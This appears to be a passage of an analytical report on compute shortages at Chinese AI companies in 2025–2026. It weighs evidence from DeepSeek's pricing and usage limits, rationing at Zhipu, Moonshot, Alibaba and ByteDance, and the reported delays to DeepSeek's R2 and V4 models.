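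But competition doesn't explain why the cut was so deep. Fortune also reported that other Chinese developers were raising prices and withdrawing unlimited subscriptions when V4 came out, so DeepSeek could have undercut them at 15 yuan. 财能圈 quotes a leaked record of a May investor meeting in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that cutting prices further would not increase demand and that the company did not set prices to maximise revenue or profit. If the record is genuine, DeepSeek was not simply cutting prices to gain market share.

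Pro may also have had spare capacity at 24 yuan. Flash cost a twelfth as much, so many developers may have decided that the larger model wasn't worth the extra money, leaving some of Pro's limited capacity idle. A price cut would then have brought those chips into use, although Pro would have needed four times the traffic to earn the same revenue. One day of sales is very little evidence for such a decision.

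Finally, DeepSeek could keep demand within its capacity without charging a high price, because it can limit how many requests each customer has in progress and make the rest wait. Access then goes to customers who are willing to wait instead of those who are willing to pay more. DeepSeek had made a similar choice in February 2025, when it suspended top-ups instead of raising prices. However, the caps of 500 and 2,500 requests come from its autumn documentation and may have been different in April.

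Competition probably prompted the discount. Efficiency let DeepSeek afford it, and usage limits kept the extra demand manageable for a while. So the cut doesn't contradict DeepSeek's statement that it was short of high-end chips. But the limits soon stopped being enough. On 22 July the service failed for about four hours, and two weeks later DeepSeek warned customers of a "significant" price increase.

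### What peak pricing reveals

As in 2025, DeepSeek timed its prices around demand in China. Peak hours covered the Chinese working day except the lunch break. By late October they also excluded weekends and Chinese public holidays, so the higher price applied for only 35 of the 168 hours in an ordinary week.

A peak surcharge suggests that capacity is tight at those hours, but it is poor evidence that a company cannot buy chips. DIGITIMES's *DeepSeek V4 introduces utility-style AI pricing* (2026) compared DeepSeek's plan to the way cloud computing and electricity are sold. Electricity companies often charge more at busy times even when they could build more power stations, because a station that runs for only a few hours a day is an expensive way to meet demand. An AI company that could buy all the chips it wanted might likewise charge more at peak hours rather than buy servers that would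 sit idle at night.

The off-peak price is more revealing, because DeepSeek would have had no reason to raise it if it only needed to move work out of the afternoon. The June plan would have left that price unchanged, but in August DeepSeek also raised Pro's off-peak output price, from 6 yuan to 13.5. Under the weekday timetable, a customer whose use was spread evenly over the week paid an average of about 16 yuan, 2.7 times the earlier price.

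DeepSeek may have been short of capacity at night too, perhaps because it used the chips for research when the load dropped, as it had in 2025. Or it may have wanted more revenue. Fortune reported that DeepSeek was raising a very large amount of money at the time and preparing to list its shares. It is not possible to tell from the prices alone which reason mattered more.

### Limits on free users in November

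Demand for DeepSeek's models kept growing after it raised prices. OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers access many companies' models, handled 15.8 trillion tokens for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash in the week of 14 September and 59.2 trillion in the week ending 15 November (Yicai, 2026, in *调用量冲上全球第一，DeepSeek开始对免费用户“限额”了*). The November total made it the most-used model on the site. That total works out to about 8.5 trillion tokens a day, 11 times what DeepSeek's whole service processed on the day in February 2025 for which it published totals. Other companies also host the model, so some of this traffic may not have run on DeepSeek's own chips.

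The service also became less reliable. Counts of the incidents on DeepSeek's status page between the start of October and mid-November range from five to ten. The highest count, from *因算力不足DeepSeek限定对话额度，近期故障了10次* (2026) in 南方都市报 (Southern Metropolis Daily), includes some incidents that affected only search tools. Most incidents lasted minutes or tens of minutes. The worst, on 15 October, lasted more than four hours and affected the website, app and API at the same time. DeepSeek compensated its API customers with credit. From August to October, the Flash API was available 99.46% of the time, according to DoNews's *曝 DeepSeek 应用及网页端实施限额，长对话与日额度双双受限* (2026), which means about 12 hours of downtime.

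On 15 November, users of DeepSeek's free website and app began to run into limits. Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Sets New Limits for Free Users Due to Insufficient Computing Power* (2026) reported that, after less than two hours, some received a message that they had used up their daily quota "due to busy servers". DeepSeek capped a single input at about 40,000 characters. When users gave it a long document, it told them it could read only the first 20 pages or 10,000 tokens because it lacked computing power (财新网, 2026, in *分析｜算力掣肘下 国产AI实验室如何保增长*).

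DeepSeek also stopped people from continuing long conversations that they had left inactive, again citing a lack of computing power. 财新网, Caixin's Chinese site, quotes a notice that sets the limit at 72 hours, while TechNode's *DeepSeek users report chat limits as the service cites capacity constraints* (2026) gives seven days. Both are probably right, since Phoenix Tech's *DeepSeek开始限额了，这里是一份最全“搬家”手册* (2026), a guide to moving chats elsewhere, found that some users had received one notice and some the other. DeepSeek had published no general rule, so it is unclear whether it was testing two limits or had switched from one to the other.

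Blocking old conversations saves the computing power needed to revive them, according to *没收过钱的DeepSeek，限个流就成罪人了？* (2026), from the technology outlet Chaping. DeepSeek clears a conversation's cache after a few hours to a few days. Chaping estimates that sending just "hello" to a week-old conversation of 200,000 characters then takes as much computing power as 15 to 40 ordinary exchanges in the same chat. 南方都市报 cites a different analysis, that idle chats occupy scarce chip memory, but this is less convincing because idle chats don't stay in the cache for long.

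DeepSeek had already restricted free use in May, when it limited how often free users could repeat a request and stopped them from uploading files in its "expert" mode. 21st Century Business Herald's *DeepSeek成立以来首次限制免费用户* (2026) treats those limits as a measure against people who used automated programs to exploit the free service. The November limits affected ordinary people who wrote long stories or edited theses with the chatbot.

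DeepSeek may also have had a commercial reason for the limits. The day before they appeared, IT之家's *DeepSeek前端代码出现“额度耗尽”提示，开发者猜测将首次推出C端付费方案* (2026) reported that developers had found quota-management code on DeepSeek's website that mentioned a "Coding Plan". DeepSeek had about 130 million monthly users, but almost all of its revenue came from the API. If it planned to sell subscriptions, it would have a reason to make the free version worse, and a lack of computing power would be a convenient excuse.

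But DeepSeek had no subscription to sell. Users were asking to pay for one, and in its notice about old conversations DeepSeek suggested that they export their history to another app. That advice could still benefit DeepSeek, because two days earlier it had opened many of the app's functions to API developers and published the code for a chat program that ran on its paid API. Still, the details of the limits fit a shortage of computing power well. Long documents and revived conversations are among the free requests that use the most computation, so limiting them saves a lot of it without affecting most people's short chats.

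The limits did not apply to the API. An industry insider told Yicai Global that DeepSeek might have to choose between training models, serving paying developers and offering free chat. Free users were the easiest to limit because doing so lost DeepSeek no revenue, so their quotas are weaker evidence of a severe shortage than the suspension of top-ups in 2025, when DeepSeek stopped accepting payments.

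DeepSeek was still applying the limits on 20 November, when ifanr's *告别“服务器繁忙”与长对话限制，这几招让你继续畅用DeepSeek* (2026) advised frustrated users to pay for the API instead. By then, angry users had filled app stores with one-star reviews. The only change that week favored API customers. DeepSeek dropped its separate charges for web searches its models run while answering a request, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek drops separate fees for model-triggered web searches* (2026). It had planned to start charging for them on 1 November.

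A lack of money was probably not the immediate problem. Yicai cites reports that DeepSeek raised 105.5 billion yuan in October from Tencent, the battery maker CATL and other investors, and that the market expected most of it to be spent on computing infrastructure. Even with unrestricted access to chips, DeepSeek could hardly have used that money to buy servers and get them running by mid-November.

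## Sales halts and quotas at other Chinese providers

Chinese companies were already rationing AI services before DeepSeek became famous. In June 2024, *China's AI companies are reportedly rationing the use of their services* (Lim, 2024) relayed a report from the technology site The Information that a lack of chips was forcing several companies to limit use. The video platform Kuaishou had capped the number of people who could try its new video generator, Kling, to avoid running out of computing capacity. Moonshot AI was warning users of its Kimi chatbot that computing power might be insufficient at peak hours. Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance were telling business customers with heavy needs to wait in line.

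The evidence for these cases is uneven. Companies usually limit the number of people who test a new product, so Kling's cap would be weak evidence without The Information's explanation of it. That report is also the only source for the queues for business customers. ByteDance wouldn't comment on "market rumors", and Alibaba and Baidu did not respond. But any Kimi user could see Moonshot's warning. All of this happened more than seven months before DeepSeek suspended top-ups, so the surge in demand for R1 cannot have started the problem.

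In November 2023, Alibaba blamed US export controls when it abandoned a plan to spin off its cloud business, and warned that the controls could harm its ability to serve customers. The listed company was warning of a risk and did not report that customers were already waiting.

### Zhipu's coding plan

Zhipu AI, also known as Z.ai and listed in Hong Kong as Knowledge Atlas, sells a coding plan that competes with Anthropic's Claude. On 21 January 2026, less than two weeks after its stock market debut, Zhipu announced that it would cut daily sales of new subscriptions to 20% of the previous level. The cap began on 23 January, with each day's batch released at 10 a.m. Zhipu blamed a surge of users after the release of its GLM-4.7 model and called the strain temporary, but gave no end date, according to Wallstreetcn's *Demand is too hot! KNOWLEDGE ATLAS AI is in urgent need* (2026).

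Customers had been running into errors and slow replies on weekday afternoons, when most programmers are at work. That fits a service with enough capacity for most of the day but not for the peak. A cap on new sales doesn't lower the existing peak, because current subscribers can keep renewing. If Zhipu had been adding 1,000 subscribers a day, it would now add 200, and its load would still grow unless enough existing subscribers left. The cap gave Zhipu more time, which would only have been useful if it expected to get more computing power or to serve its users more efficiently.

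On 12 February Zhipu raised the plan's price by at least 30% for new subscribers, saying this was to accommodate the rapid increase in users (Li and Cash, 2026, *Chinese AI startup Zhipu hikes prices for coding plan as demand rises*). The increase is weaker evidence of a shortage than the daily cap, which turned customers away. If the cap was still in force and the batches were selling out, a higher price would mostly have brought in more money from the same number of customers, though Zhipu could have spent that money on chips.

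The release of GLM-5, Zhipu's next flagship model, worsened the shortage of computing power. Zhipu could not give the model to everyone who had paid for the plan, so it started with the customers who paid most. Zhong reported in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, that subscribers to Max, the top tier, had full access, while those on Pro might face limits at peak hours because the servers were so heavily loaded. Those on Lite, the cheapest tier, would get access in stages after the Chinese New Year holiday, and only at off-peak times.

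The off-peak condition suggests that badly tuned software was not the main problem. If Zhipu could offer GLM-5 to its cheapest tier when other customers were not busy, its chips could run the model well enough, but it did not have enough of them to meet afternoon demand.

Zhipu apologised on the weekend of 21–22 February for unclear rules, an overly slow rollout of GLM-5 and a badly designed upgrade for existing subscribers. These are management failures, but Zhipu also said that traffic had exceeded its expectations and that it had not expanded capacity fast enough to keep up. It offered refunds to affected Lite and Pro subscribers who cancelled by 6 March.

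Lv and Zhang report in *Chinese AI Startups MiniMax, DeepSeek, Moonshot Face Distillation Accusations* that Zhipu also appealed to Chinese and foreign makers of GPUs, the chips most AI services run on. A company that could rent all the chips it needed at a workable price would have little reason to ask for help in public. The appeal is therefore some of the best evidence that a Chinese provider was short of chips, and not only of capacity, though it does not establish why the chips were hard to get.

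Zhipu's admission is more believable because a newly listed company has good reason not to advertise that it cannot serve its customers. Its shares fell almost 23% on the next trading day. Some of that fall probably had other causes, because shares in MiniMax, a rival start-up which had made no such announcement, dropped more than 13% the same day. Zhipu's stock recovered much of the loss a day later.

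Zhipu again refunded coding-plan customers on 13 April, according to an AI-generated digest accompanying Caixin's April article on rationing. If that is right, Zhipu was still dealing with dissatisfied customers more than 11 weeks after the sales cap began. The digest doesn't include the reason for the refunds or how many customers received them, and it's unclear whether the cap was still in place by then.

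The Information has since reported that Zhipu is considering designing its own chip. Three people with direct knowledge of the plan told the site that computing power was a growing constraint because of rising demand and US export controls. Two of them said Zhipu had made preliminary inquiries with Chinese chip design companies but had not chosen one.

This is a rare case of people close to a provider naming export controls as a cause of its shortage, although they spoke anonymously. The plan itself is weaker evidence. A new chip usually takes years to design and manufacture, so it could not have helped Zhipu in 2026, and preliminary inquiries cost very little. Companies also design chips to save money. Google and Amazon do this even though they can buy as many chips as Nvidia will sell them.

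### Moonshot's three launches

Moonshot had trouble serving Kimi after each of three model launches in 2026, according to a column by 刘 (2026), *Kimi突然道歉，给出大额补偿* ("Kimi suddenly apologises and offers generous compensation"). After Moonshot released K2.6 on 20 April, some paying users had to queue, and some features briefly stopped working. An accounting error by Moonshot also used up some customers' allowances too fast. On the evening of 22 April, Moonshot reset every subscriber's allowance for the month.

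That looks like an ordinary launch surge. The reset also suggests that Moonshot did not expect a long shortage, because it let customers use more computing power when some were already queuing.

The July launch was much more serious. Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July, according to the Beijing government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026). DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion. Even if each parameter takes up only half a byte, K3's parameters need about 1,400 GB of memory, and users' conversations need more on top of that. Storing the parameters alone would take 18 chips with 80 GB each, the capacity of an H800. Moonshot would need many such groups of chips to serve a large number of users.

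Demand for K3 exceeded Moonshot's capacity despite the model's high price. A million tokens of output cost 100 yuan through the API, as 凤凰网科技's *Kimi K3发布三天后暂停新会员订阅，月之暗面称算力已逼近极限* (2026) reported, about 17 times what DeepSeek was then charging for V4-Pro. 虎嗅's *月之暗面发布Kimi K3开源模型，API涨价3倍，会员体系调整引争议* (2026) calculates that the output price had nearly quadrupled since K2.6, Moonshot's previous model.

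Late on 19 July, three days after the launch, Moonshot stopped selling subscriptions to new consumers. It said in its English announcement that "demand has pushed close to the limits of our current capacity" and added, "Our GPUs are feeling it", according to *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026). Moonshot promised to add capacity as fast as it could and to reopen subscriptions in batches. *月之暗面Kimi：算力紧缺，即日起暂停C端新用户订阅* (杨, 2026) reproduces the full Chinese notice, which has "computing power shortage" in its title. In that notice, Moonshot promised to devote existing computing power to current subscribers and gradually return sales to normal.

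Moonshot did not mention export controls in either announcement. Shen and other journalists made that connection themselves. Moonshot described a surge of requests far beyond its forecasts, and Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, largely agreed in ABC News' *China's new AI model halts new subscriptions as demand swamps capacity* (2026). Su said Moonshot did not have enough chips for the surge, but the main reason was more likely that it failed to foresee how popular K3 would be.

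#### Who could still buy

The halt was narrower than some headlines implied. Moonshot continued to sell K3 through its API, and existing subscribers could renew. They could also upgrade from the 199-yuan tier to the 699-yuan tier, according to Kimi's *Notice on Membership Subscription Plan Adjustments* (2026), published the next day. Moonshot was therefore still willing to sell more computing power, but only to existing customers.

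Moonshot had stopped selling new subscriptions, the smaller part of its business. The API brought in more than 70% of its revenue, according to 虎嗅. API customers pay for every token, whereas a subscriber who runs agents all day pays the same as one who asks a few questions, so with limited chips Moonshot had a financial reason to restrict subscriptions first. Some newer subscribers on cheap plans complained that limits on computing power kept them from using what they had paid for, and heavy users said that even the 699-yuan tier ran out too fast.

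K3 tends to keep revising work that is already nearly good enough. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, called it a neurotic model, though not necessarily a bad one. Each extra round of revision uses more tokens, so Moonshot needed more chips for each task as well as for its new users.

#### A shortage or a price rise?

Moonshot had another possible motive for stopping sales. In the same announcement, it said that new subscribers would have to buy the chatbot and the coding tool separately. Moonshot said the split was meant to match computing power to users more precisely, according to 每日经济新闻's *月之暗面Kimi称算力紧缺* (2026), but many users saw the change as a price rise. According to 虎嗅, a 269-yuan tier would replace the 199-yuan one, and the coding allowance at 699 yuan would shrink from 60 units to 40. Moonshot admitted that it had explained the changes badly and agreed to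 revise them.

Moonshot had no plans on sale to new consumers just as K3 was attracting worldwide attention. On 17 July the company had recorded its largest ever one-day rise in annualised revenue, according to its president, Zhang Yutong. In its notice of 20 July, Moonshot attributed the delay in selling its new plans to "computing capacity constraints". The company was probably changing its prices too, but that alone doesn't explain the delay, because it could have started selling the new, more expensive plans at once.

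Moonshot was not short of money either. It had completed four funding rounds that year and raised more than $3.9 billion in total, according to 虎嗅. As with DeepSeek in November, though, raising money earlier in the year does not guarantee that servers are ready on launch day.

#### How long the halt lasted

It is not clear when sales reopened. On 20 July Moonshot said it had not yet decided when to launch the new plans, and a day later Subscription Insider's *Moonshot AI Pauses New Kimi Subscriptions to Protect Existing Members* (2026) reported that there was still no timetable. On 27 July TechRadar's *I tried to test China’s newest ChatGPT rival but couldn’t get in* described a journalist downloading the app but being unable to use it because too many people were already trying to. That is one person's experience, but it suggests that Kimi was still overloaded eight days after the halt began.

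Kimi's *Membership Pricing and Plan Overview* lists the new plans with prices as of 19 October. Moonshot had apparently reopened sales by then, so the halt lasted between a few days and three months. The page still tells readers to check whether they are eligible to buy, so Moonshot may still have been limiting sales in some way. A halt of two weeks would fit a surge that Moonshot failed to predict, while one of three months would suggest that it could not easily get more chips.

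The new plans were less harsh than those Moonshot had proposed in July. Moonshot kept the 199-yuan tier and included the coding tool in every plan except the cheapest, which cost 49 yuan. It also dropped the weekly limit on coding for new subscribers, but kept a limit on how much they could use in any five hours. A five-hour limit controls peaks better than a weekly one because it stops people from using a week's allowance in one afternoon.

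Moonshot also eased its shortage by publishing K3's parameters in late July, which let other companies host the model. By 27 July, within about 11 days of the launch, seven companies were offering K3 on OpenRouter, most of them at the same price as Moonshot (Willison, 2026). This did not directly help people who wanted a Kimi subscription, but every developer who moved to another host freed capacity on Moonshot's chips.

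#### Limits again in October

Limits returned when Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, an even larger model, on 24 October. Two days later the company apologised to subscribers for slowing or blocking their requests and for using up their allowances unnecessarily. It restored 25% of every subscriber's monthly allowance, about a week's worth, according to Reuters' *Moonshot resets subscriber quotas after Kimi K3.1 Pro launch issues* (2026).

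*单Token降价撞上Agent高消耗，Kimi K3.1 Pro上线48小时即致歉，补偿25%用量* (李, 2026) collected users' examples of how fast they used their allowances. One subscriber on the 199-yuan tier used 70% of a five-hour allowance by asking the model to install one add-on. Another asked a group of agents to make 100 artworks for a gallery, and the allowance ran out in about a minute, before the agents had produced any. The program then repeatedly returned error 429, which means that a customer has exceeded a limit.

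A third user's figures are less alarming. An hour of normal use took up 27% of the five-hour allowance and 1.07% of the monthly one. At that rate the monthly allowance would last about 93 hours, a little over half of a full-time programmer's monthly hours. The plan was usable, but too small for someone who wanted to work with an agent all day.

In its apology, reproduced in 扬子晚报's *会员使用K3.1 Pro时出现限流及不必要的额度消耗，月之暗面Kimi致歉，公布补偿方案* (2026), Moonshot wrote that the problem was its own and that it should have fixed it sooner. This time it did not blame a lack of computing power. It had changed its settings and was reducing the length of answers and the number of subagents, the helper agents that handle parts of a task for the model. Those reductions also save capacity. If the changes cut the tokens in an average task by a fifth, the same chips could complete 25% more tasks.

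李 regards the October limits as a worse version of the July problem, but the evidence for a shortage in October is weaker. Moonshot gave every subscriber an extra week of use and cut its API prices at about the same time, which would both increase the load. A company at the limit of its capacity would be unlikely to do either, unless it was confident that the new settings would save more computing power than the extra use would consume.

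### MiniMax and the large technology companies

Reports of rationing at MiniMax and China's largest technology companies are much less detailed. Most, including those about Alibaba's coding plan and ByteDance's phone feature, come from the AI-generated digest that accompanies Caixin's April article.

The digest correctly reports Zhipu's 20% sales cap in January and its price increase in February, and the digest's figure for DeepSeek's outage in March matches one that other outlets published. The digest therefore seems broadly accurate, but these checks don't confirm its other items, and two of its entries describe events imprecisely.

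Alibaba's Qwen unit, which develops its AI models, reportedly suspended non-essential work across departments over the Spring Festival holiday in February. One description gives the purpose as freeing up computing power for AI models, and another as giving priority to training. These would be different kinds of shortage. Alibaba was short of capacity for users if it moved the chips to its public chatbot. If it moved them to training, it was choosing to build its next model faster, and users gained nothing.

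The digest describes the API of the other provider, MiniMax, as "overloaded or suspended" because of a shortage of computing power, and uses the same words for Moonshot. The summarising program may have taken one general sentence about several start-ups and applied it to each. This is the weakest of the cases because the digest gives no date, length or cause for any specific failure at MiniMax.

Alibaba Cloud's coding plan is a clearer example. After the company stopped selling the basic version in April, customers could buy only a premium one, which often sold out. Alibaba probably lacked the capacity to serve more customers at that price. If it had withdrawn the basic plan only to push customers towards a more expensive one, it would have wanted to sell as many premium plans as possible.

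Alibaba may have withdrawn its cheapest plan because it was losing money on customers who ran agents, even if it had chips to spare. Many customers were using coding plans to run OpenClaw, an open-source agent program that can use tens or hundreds of times as many tokens as a chat. A fixed-price plan can lose money on such customers, and Anthropic had stopped its own subscribers from using OpenClaw in early April.

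Alibaba had been trying to attract those users only two months before. 每日经济新闻 reported in a February headline that Alibaba Cloud had slashed token prices for people who kept a "lobster", the Chinese nickname for OpenClaw. Alibaba would hardly have done that if it was already turning customers away. Either its spare capacity disappeared between February and April, perhaps because the offer was so popular, or it had underestimated how much computing power these customers would use.

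ByteDance had even more users to serve, with 345 million people using its Doubao assistant each month by May 2026. According to the Caixin digest, ByteDance limited access to Doubao several times and switched off the phone feature during the Spring Festival, both to prevent failures and to save chips. These measures seem to have been a precaution for a holiday when use was likely to rise sharply. They suggest that ByteDance had little spare capacity for a few days of very high demand, but they aren't evidence of a shortage in an ordinary week.

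In May ByteDance introduced paid tiers for Doubao, priced from 68 to 500 yuan. 每日经济新闻 attributed this to a computing bill that the company could no longer afford. A high bill does not by itself show a shortage of chips, because ByteDance would have had the same reason to charge if it had plenty of chips but free users brought in too little money to cover the cost of running them.

ByteDance also imposed quotas from time to time on heavy users of its cloud service, as did Tencent and Baidu. Quotas alone are weak evidence of a shortage, but intermittent ones are stronger evidence, because a company that only wanted to share its service fairly would keep the same quota all year.

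### Start-ups that rent and companies that own

| Company | Limit | Who reported it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuaishou, 2024 | Cap on the number of Kling testers | Lim, relaying The Information | Unknown |
| Moonshot, 2024 | Warnings of insufficient power at peak hours | Lim, relaying The Information; visible to users | Unknown |
| Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance, 2024 | Queues for heavy business customers | Lim, relaying The Information; not confirmed by the companies | Unknown |
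| Zhipu, January 2026 | New coding-plan sales cut to 20% | The company | From 23 January, with no announced end |
| Zhipu, February 2026 | GLM-5 released by tier, with peak-hour limits | The company | At least until after the New Year holiday |
| Moonshot, April 2026 | Queues and unavailable features | Users; the company responded | About two days |
| Moonshot, July 2026 | No new consumer subscriptions | The company | From 19 July until 19 October at the latest |
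| Moonshot, October 2026 | Limits on K3.1 Pro requests | Users, then the company | At least two days |
| Alibaba, April 2026 | Basic coding plan withdrawn, premium plan often sold out | Caixin's AI-generated digest | Unknown |
| ByteDance, February 2026 | Doubao phone feature switched off | Caixin's AI-generated digest | The Spring Festival holiday |
| ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu, by April 2026 | Quotas on heavy cloud use | Caixin's AI-generated digest | On and off |
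| MiniMax, by April 2026 | Overloaded or suspended API | Caixin's AI-generated digest | Unknown |

The start-ups announced their limits publicly, while almost everything known about the large companies comes from the press. One reason is that start-ups have fewer ways to deal with a shortage quietly. Zhipu and Moonshot each depend on one family of models, and most independent Chinese developers have no cloud business of their own, as 李 points out. They must divide a roughly fixed amount of computing power between training and serving, so unless they interrupt training, they have to turn customers away and explain why.

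Alibaba or ByteDance can take chips from another department, switch off a minor feature or make cloud customers wait, and most users would never notice. So the lack of a dramatic sales halt at Tencent or Baidu is not good evidence that they had plenty of chips.

A month after Zhipu capped sales, it was still limiting access to its new model and asking chip suppliers for help. If there had been plenty of servers to rent, it should have been able to end its shortage within weeks of announcing it. A start-up can in principle rent servers that are already running, which should be faster than building data centres, where a company has to order chips, install them and connect them to power.

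The large companies are the obvious suppliers for start-ups that need to rent chips, and in February 2025 several still had enough spare capacity to host DeepSeek's models. If Caixin is right, Chinese cloud companies were rationing access by April 2026, which would have left start-ups with fewer options for renting. The cloud companies also develop models that compete with the start-ups' models, and might prefer to keep their chips for their own. A start-up could therefore be unable to rent enough chips even when its supplier had more than it needed.

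## Delays to DeepSeek's follow-on models

After releasing R1 in January 2025, DeepSeek took 15 months to release V4, its next flagship model built from scratch. Journalists often blamed the delay on a lack of chips. But a late model is weaker evidence than a sales halt that a company lacks the computing power to serve its users, because a company that turns away paying customers usually lacks the server capacity for them. A model can also be late because a training run failed, the results were disappointing, the company lacked data or its plans changed. Even a company short of chips for training may have enough to serve its existing models.

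A company can delay launching a finished model because it lacks the capacity to serve all its users. Zhipu handled that problem by releasing GLM-5 in stages. DeepSeek has even less reason to wait, because it publishes its models' parameters and other companies can host them. In April 2026 it released V4-Pro even though it had limited capacity to serve the model. So DeepSeek probably did not hold back a finished model for lack of serving chips.

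### The date DeepSeek is supposed to have missed

DeepSeek never announced a release date for R2, the expected successor to R1. The commonly cited date, May 2025, comes from a February 2025 Reuters report. According to Li (2025), in *DeepSeek Dimisses R2 Rollout Next Week*, people familiar with the company told Reuters that it had planned to release the model in early May but now wanted to release it as soon as possible.

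Other rumoured release dates had even less support. In March the Chinese outlet Sina Technology cited a source who expected R2 on the 17th. Pandaily's *DeepSeek Officially Denies the Claim that 'R2 Will Be Released'* (2025) reported that DeepSeek's official account told users "The release of R2 is fake news". A later rumour put the launch between 15 and 30 August, but a person familiar with the company's plans denied it, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek denies rumors of August launch for R2 AI model* (2025).

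R2 was late only if DeepSeek missed a target it had set itself, rather than a date someone else made up. Missing its own target would mean that the work took longer than its managers expected. The evidence for such a target comes from anonymous sources and is only as reliable as they are. DeepSeek probably did plan to release R2 in May, since two other news organisations later gave the same month, though they may have been relying on Reuters. The plan was ambitious because May was less than four months after R1's release, and a delay of some weeks would not have been remarkable. DeepSeek never released a model under the name R2.

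### Two accounts of what held up R2

The Information published the first detailed explanation of R2's delay on 26 June 2025. Two people with knowledge of the situation told the site that DeepSeek had not set a release date because its founder, Liang Wenfeng, was not satisfied with the model's performance. Reuters' *DeepSeek's R2 AI Model Could Create Too Much Demand for Nvidia Chips* (2025) summarised the article and presented the shortage of Nvidia's H20 chips as a separate problem that could hamper adoption of R2 after its release. The United States had restricted sales of the H20 to China that April.

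The H20 shortage mattered mainly to the cloud companies that hosted DeepSeek's models. BGR's *What Happened To DeepSeek's Revolutionary R2 AI?* reported that most cloud customers who used R1 ran it on H20s. TechNode's *DeepSeek AI model faces delays amid US chip export restrictions* (2025) reported that the shortage was already affecting these customers. Cloud providers said that Chinese chips could not match Nvidia's for these models, which DeepSeek had tuned heavily for Nvidia hardware. This is evidence that China was short of chips for serving models, but it does not explain why DeepSeek hadn't finished R2.

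Several outlets nevertheless treated the two problems as one. In *AI disruptor DeepSeek's next-gen model delayed by Nvidia H20 restrictions*, Tom's Hardware said the shortage had stalled development, and TechNode attributed the delay directly to export restrictions. Both also wrote that DeepSeek had trained R1 on 50,000 Hopper chips. That number matches SemiAnalysis' estimate of DeepSeek and High-Flyer's entire stock, so the cluster that trained R1 was probably smaller.

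A shortage of training chips could still have contributed to Liang's dissatisfaction, because with more chips DeepSeek could have run more experiments or trained a larger model. But a model can also disappoint because of its data or design, and Liang may have been hard to satisfy if he wanted to repeat R1's success. DeepSeek was still improving its models. In late May it released an update that brought R1 back level with the best models from OpenAI and Google, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek's R2 is reportedly delayed as US export controls create a shortage*.

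The Financial Times gave a different explanation on 14 August 2025. After R1 came out, Chinese authorities encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's. According to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*, DeepSeek ran into persistent technical problems when it tried to train R2 on Ascend chips, and could not complete a successful training run even with Huawei engineers on site. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Ascend chips for inference. Citing three people familiar with the matter, the newspaper called the training problems the main reason R2 had slipped from May (*DeepSeek delays new AI model amid Huawei chip issues*, 2025). It also reported that labelling data for the new model had taken longer than expected.

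A chip that works well for serving can easily fail at training. V3 was trained on 2,048 chips working together for about eight weeks. They constantly exchanged results, so one unstable chip or slow connection could hold up all the others. In serving, separate groups of chips process requests from different users, so a breakdown affects only one group. Industry sources told the Financial Times that Chinese chips still trailed Nvidia's in stability, connections between chips, and software.

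If DeepSeek did move its serving to Ascend chips, its failure to train R2 on them may have left more capacity for users than the original plan would have, because those chips could answer requests instead.

Both accounts could be true. DeepSeek might have failed to train R2 on Ascend in the spring, switched to Nvidia and been unhappy with the result by June. DeepSeek confirmed neither account. It had denied the March date and otherwise did not comment on when it would release R2.

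It's also unclear how much pressure officials put on DeepSeek. The Financial Times reported that they encouraged the company, which could mean anything from a suggestion to a demand it felt unable to refuse. Days before the article, Beijing had warned AI companies to avoid buying H20s, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025). That warning came too late to affect a model due in May, but it makes the earlier encouragement more believable.

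### What DeepSeek released instead

On 21 August 2025, a week after the Financial Times report, DeepSeek released V3.1. It had 685 billion parameters and combined V3's quick answers with R1's step-by-step reasoning. Experts said it matched OpenAI's newest model on some tests (Goldman, 2025, *China's DeepSeek quietly releases an open-source rival to GPT-5*). With both abilities in one model, DeepSeek no longer needed a separate successor to R1, so R2's absence may reflect a change of plan as much as a delay.

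DeepSeek said it chose a number format in V3.1 to suit Chinese chips that would be released soon. The Decoder pointed out that Huawei's best chip at the time, the Ascend 910C, did not natively support this type of format. DeepSeek was therefore still preparing its models for Chinese hardware after the reported failure.

V3.2 followed in December, with a way of handling long inputs that used less computing power and that V4 later built on, according to *DeepSeek V4*, an unofficial timeline. Counting the May update to R1, DeepSeek had released a new model or update every three to five months. The long wait was for a new and much larger model, V4-Pro, which has more than twice as many parameters as V3.1. DeepSeek had built V3.1 on an earlier version of V3, and updating an existing model usually takes far less computing power than training a new one. The pattern therefore fits a shortage of training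 chips, but it also fits repeated failed attempts to train a new model.

### Why V4 arrived in April 2026

Reports of V4's release date were as uncertain as those about R2. The Information reported in January 2026 that DeepSeek would release a new flagship with strong coding ability. According to Gizchina's *DeepSeek V4 Expected to Launch in Late April with Massive Parameter Scale*, the model had missed two release windows by April, but DeepSeek had announced neither. CnTechPost's *Chinese AI star DeepSeek targets late Apr for V4 model release* (2026), citing a Chinese outlet, reported that Liang then told staff to expect a late-April launch. DeepSeek released the preview on 24 April, meeting the only target attributed to Liang.

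The fullest account of the delay comes from the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr, translated in ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* (2026). 36Kr attributed the delay to DeepSeek moving its training software from Nvidia to Ascend and changing how it made decisions. Its reporters learned of a fairly serious training failure in mid-2025. One insider told them that staff disagreed about the direction of training at the time, and that Liang had made demands that were hard to reconcile in practice.

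This account partly supports the Financial Times, since both describe a failed training run and a difficult move to Huawei's chips. The dates don't quite match, though, because a failure in June or July could not have caused DeepSeek to miss a deadline in May. Either there was more than one failure, or "mid-2025" loosely refers to the spring.

A social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, CCTV, gave a more flattering explanation. It said DeepSeek had spent months reworking its software to get the best performance from Ascend chips instead of rushing out new models, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek V4 delay shows shift to China chips, says CCTV account* (2026). The account is an unreliable source on DeepSeek's motives, because the government wants companies to adopt Chinese chips and a deliberate strategy sounds better than a failed training run. But it agrees with 36Kr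 that the work on Ascend took a long time.

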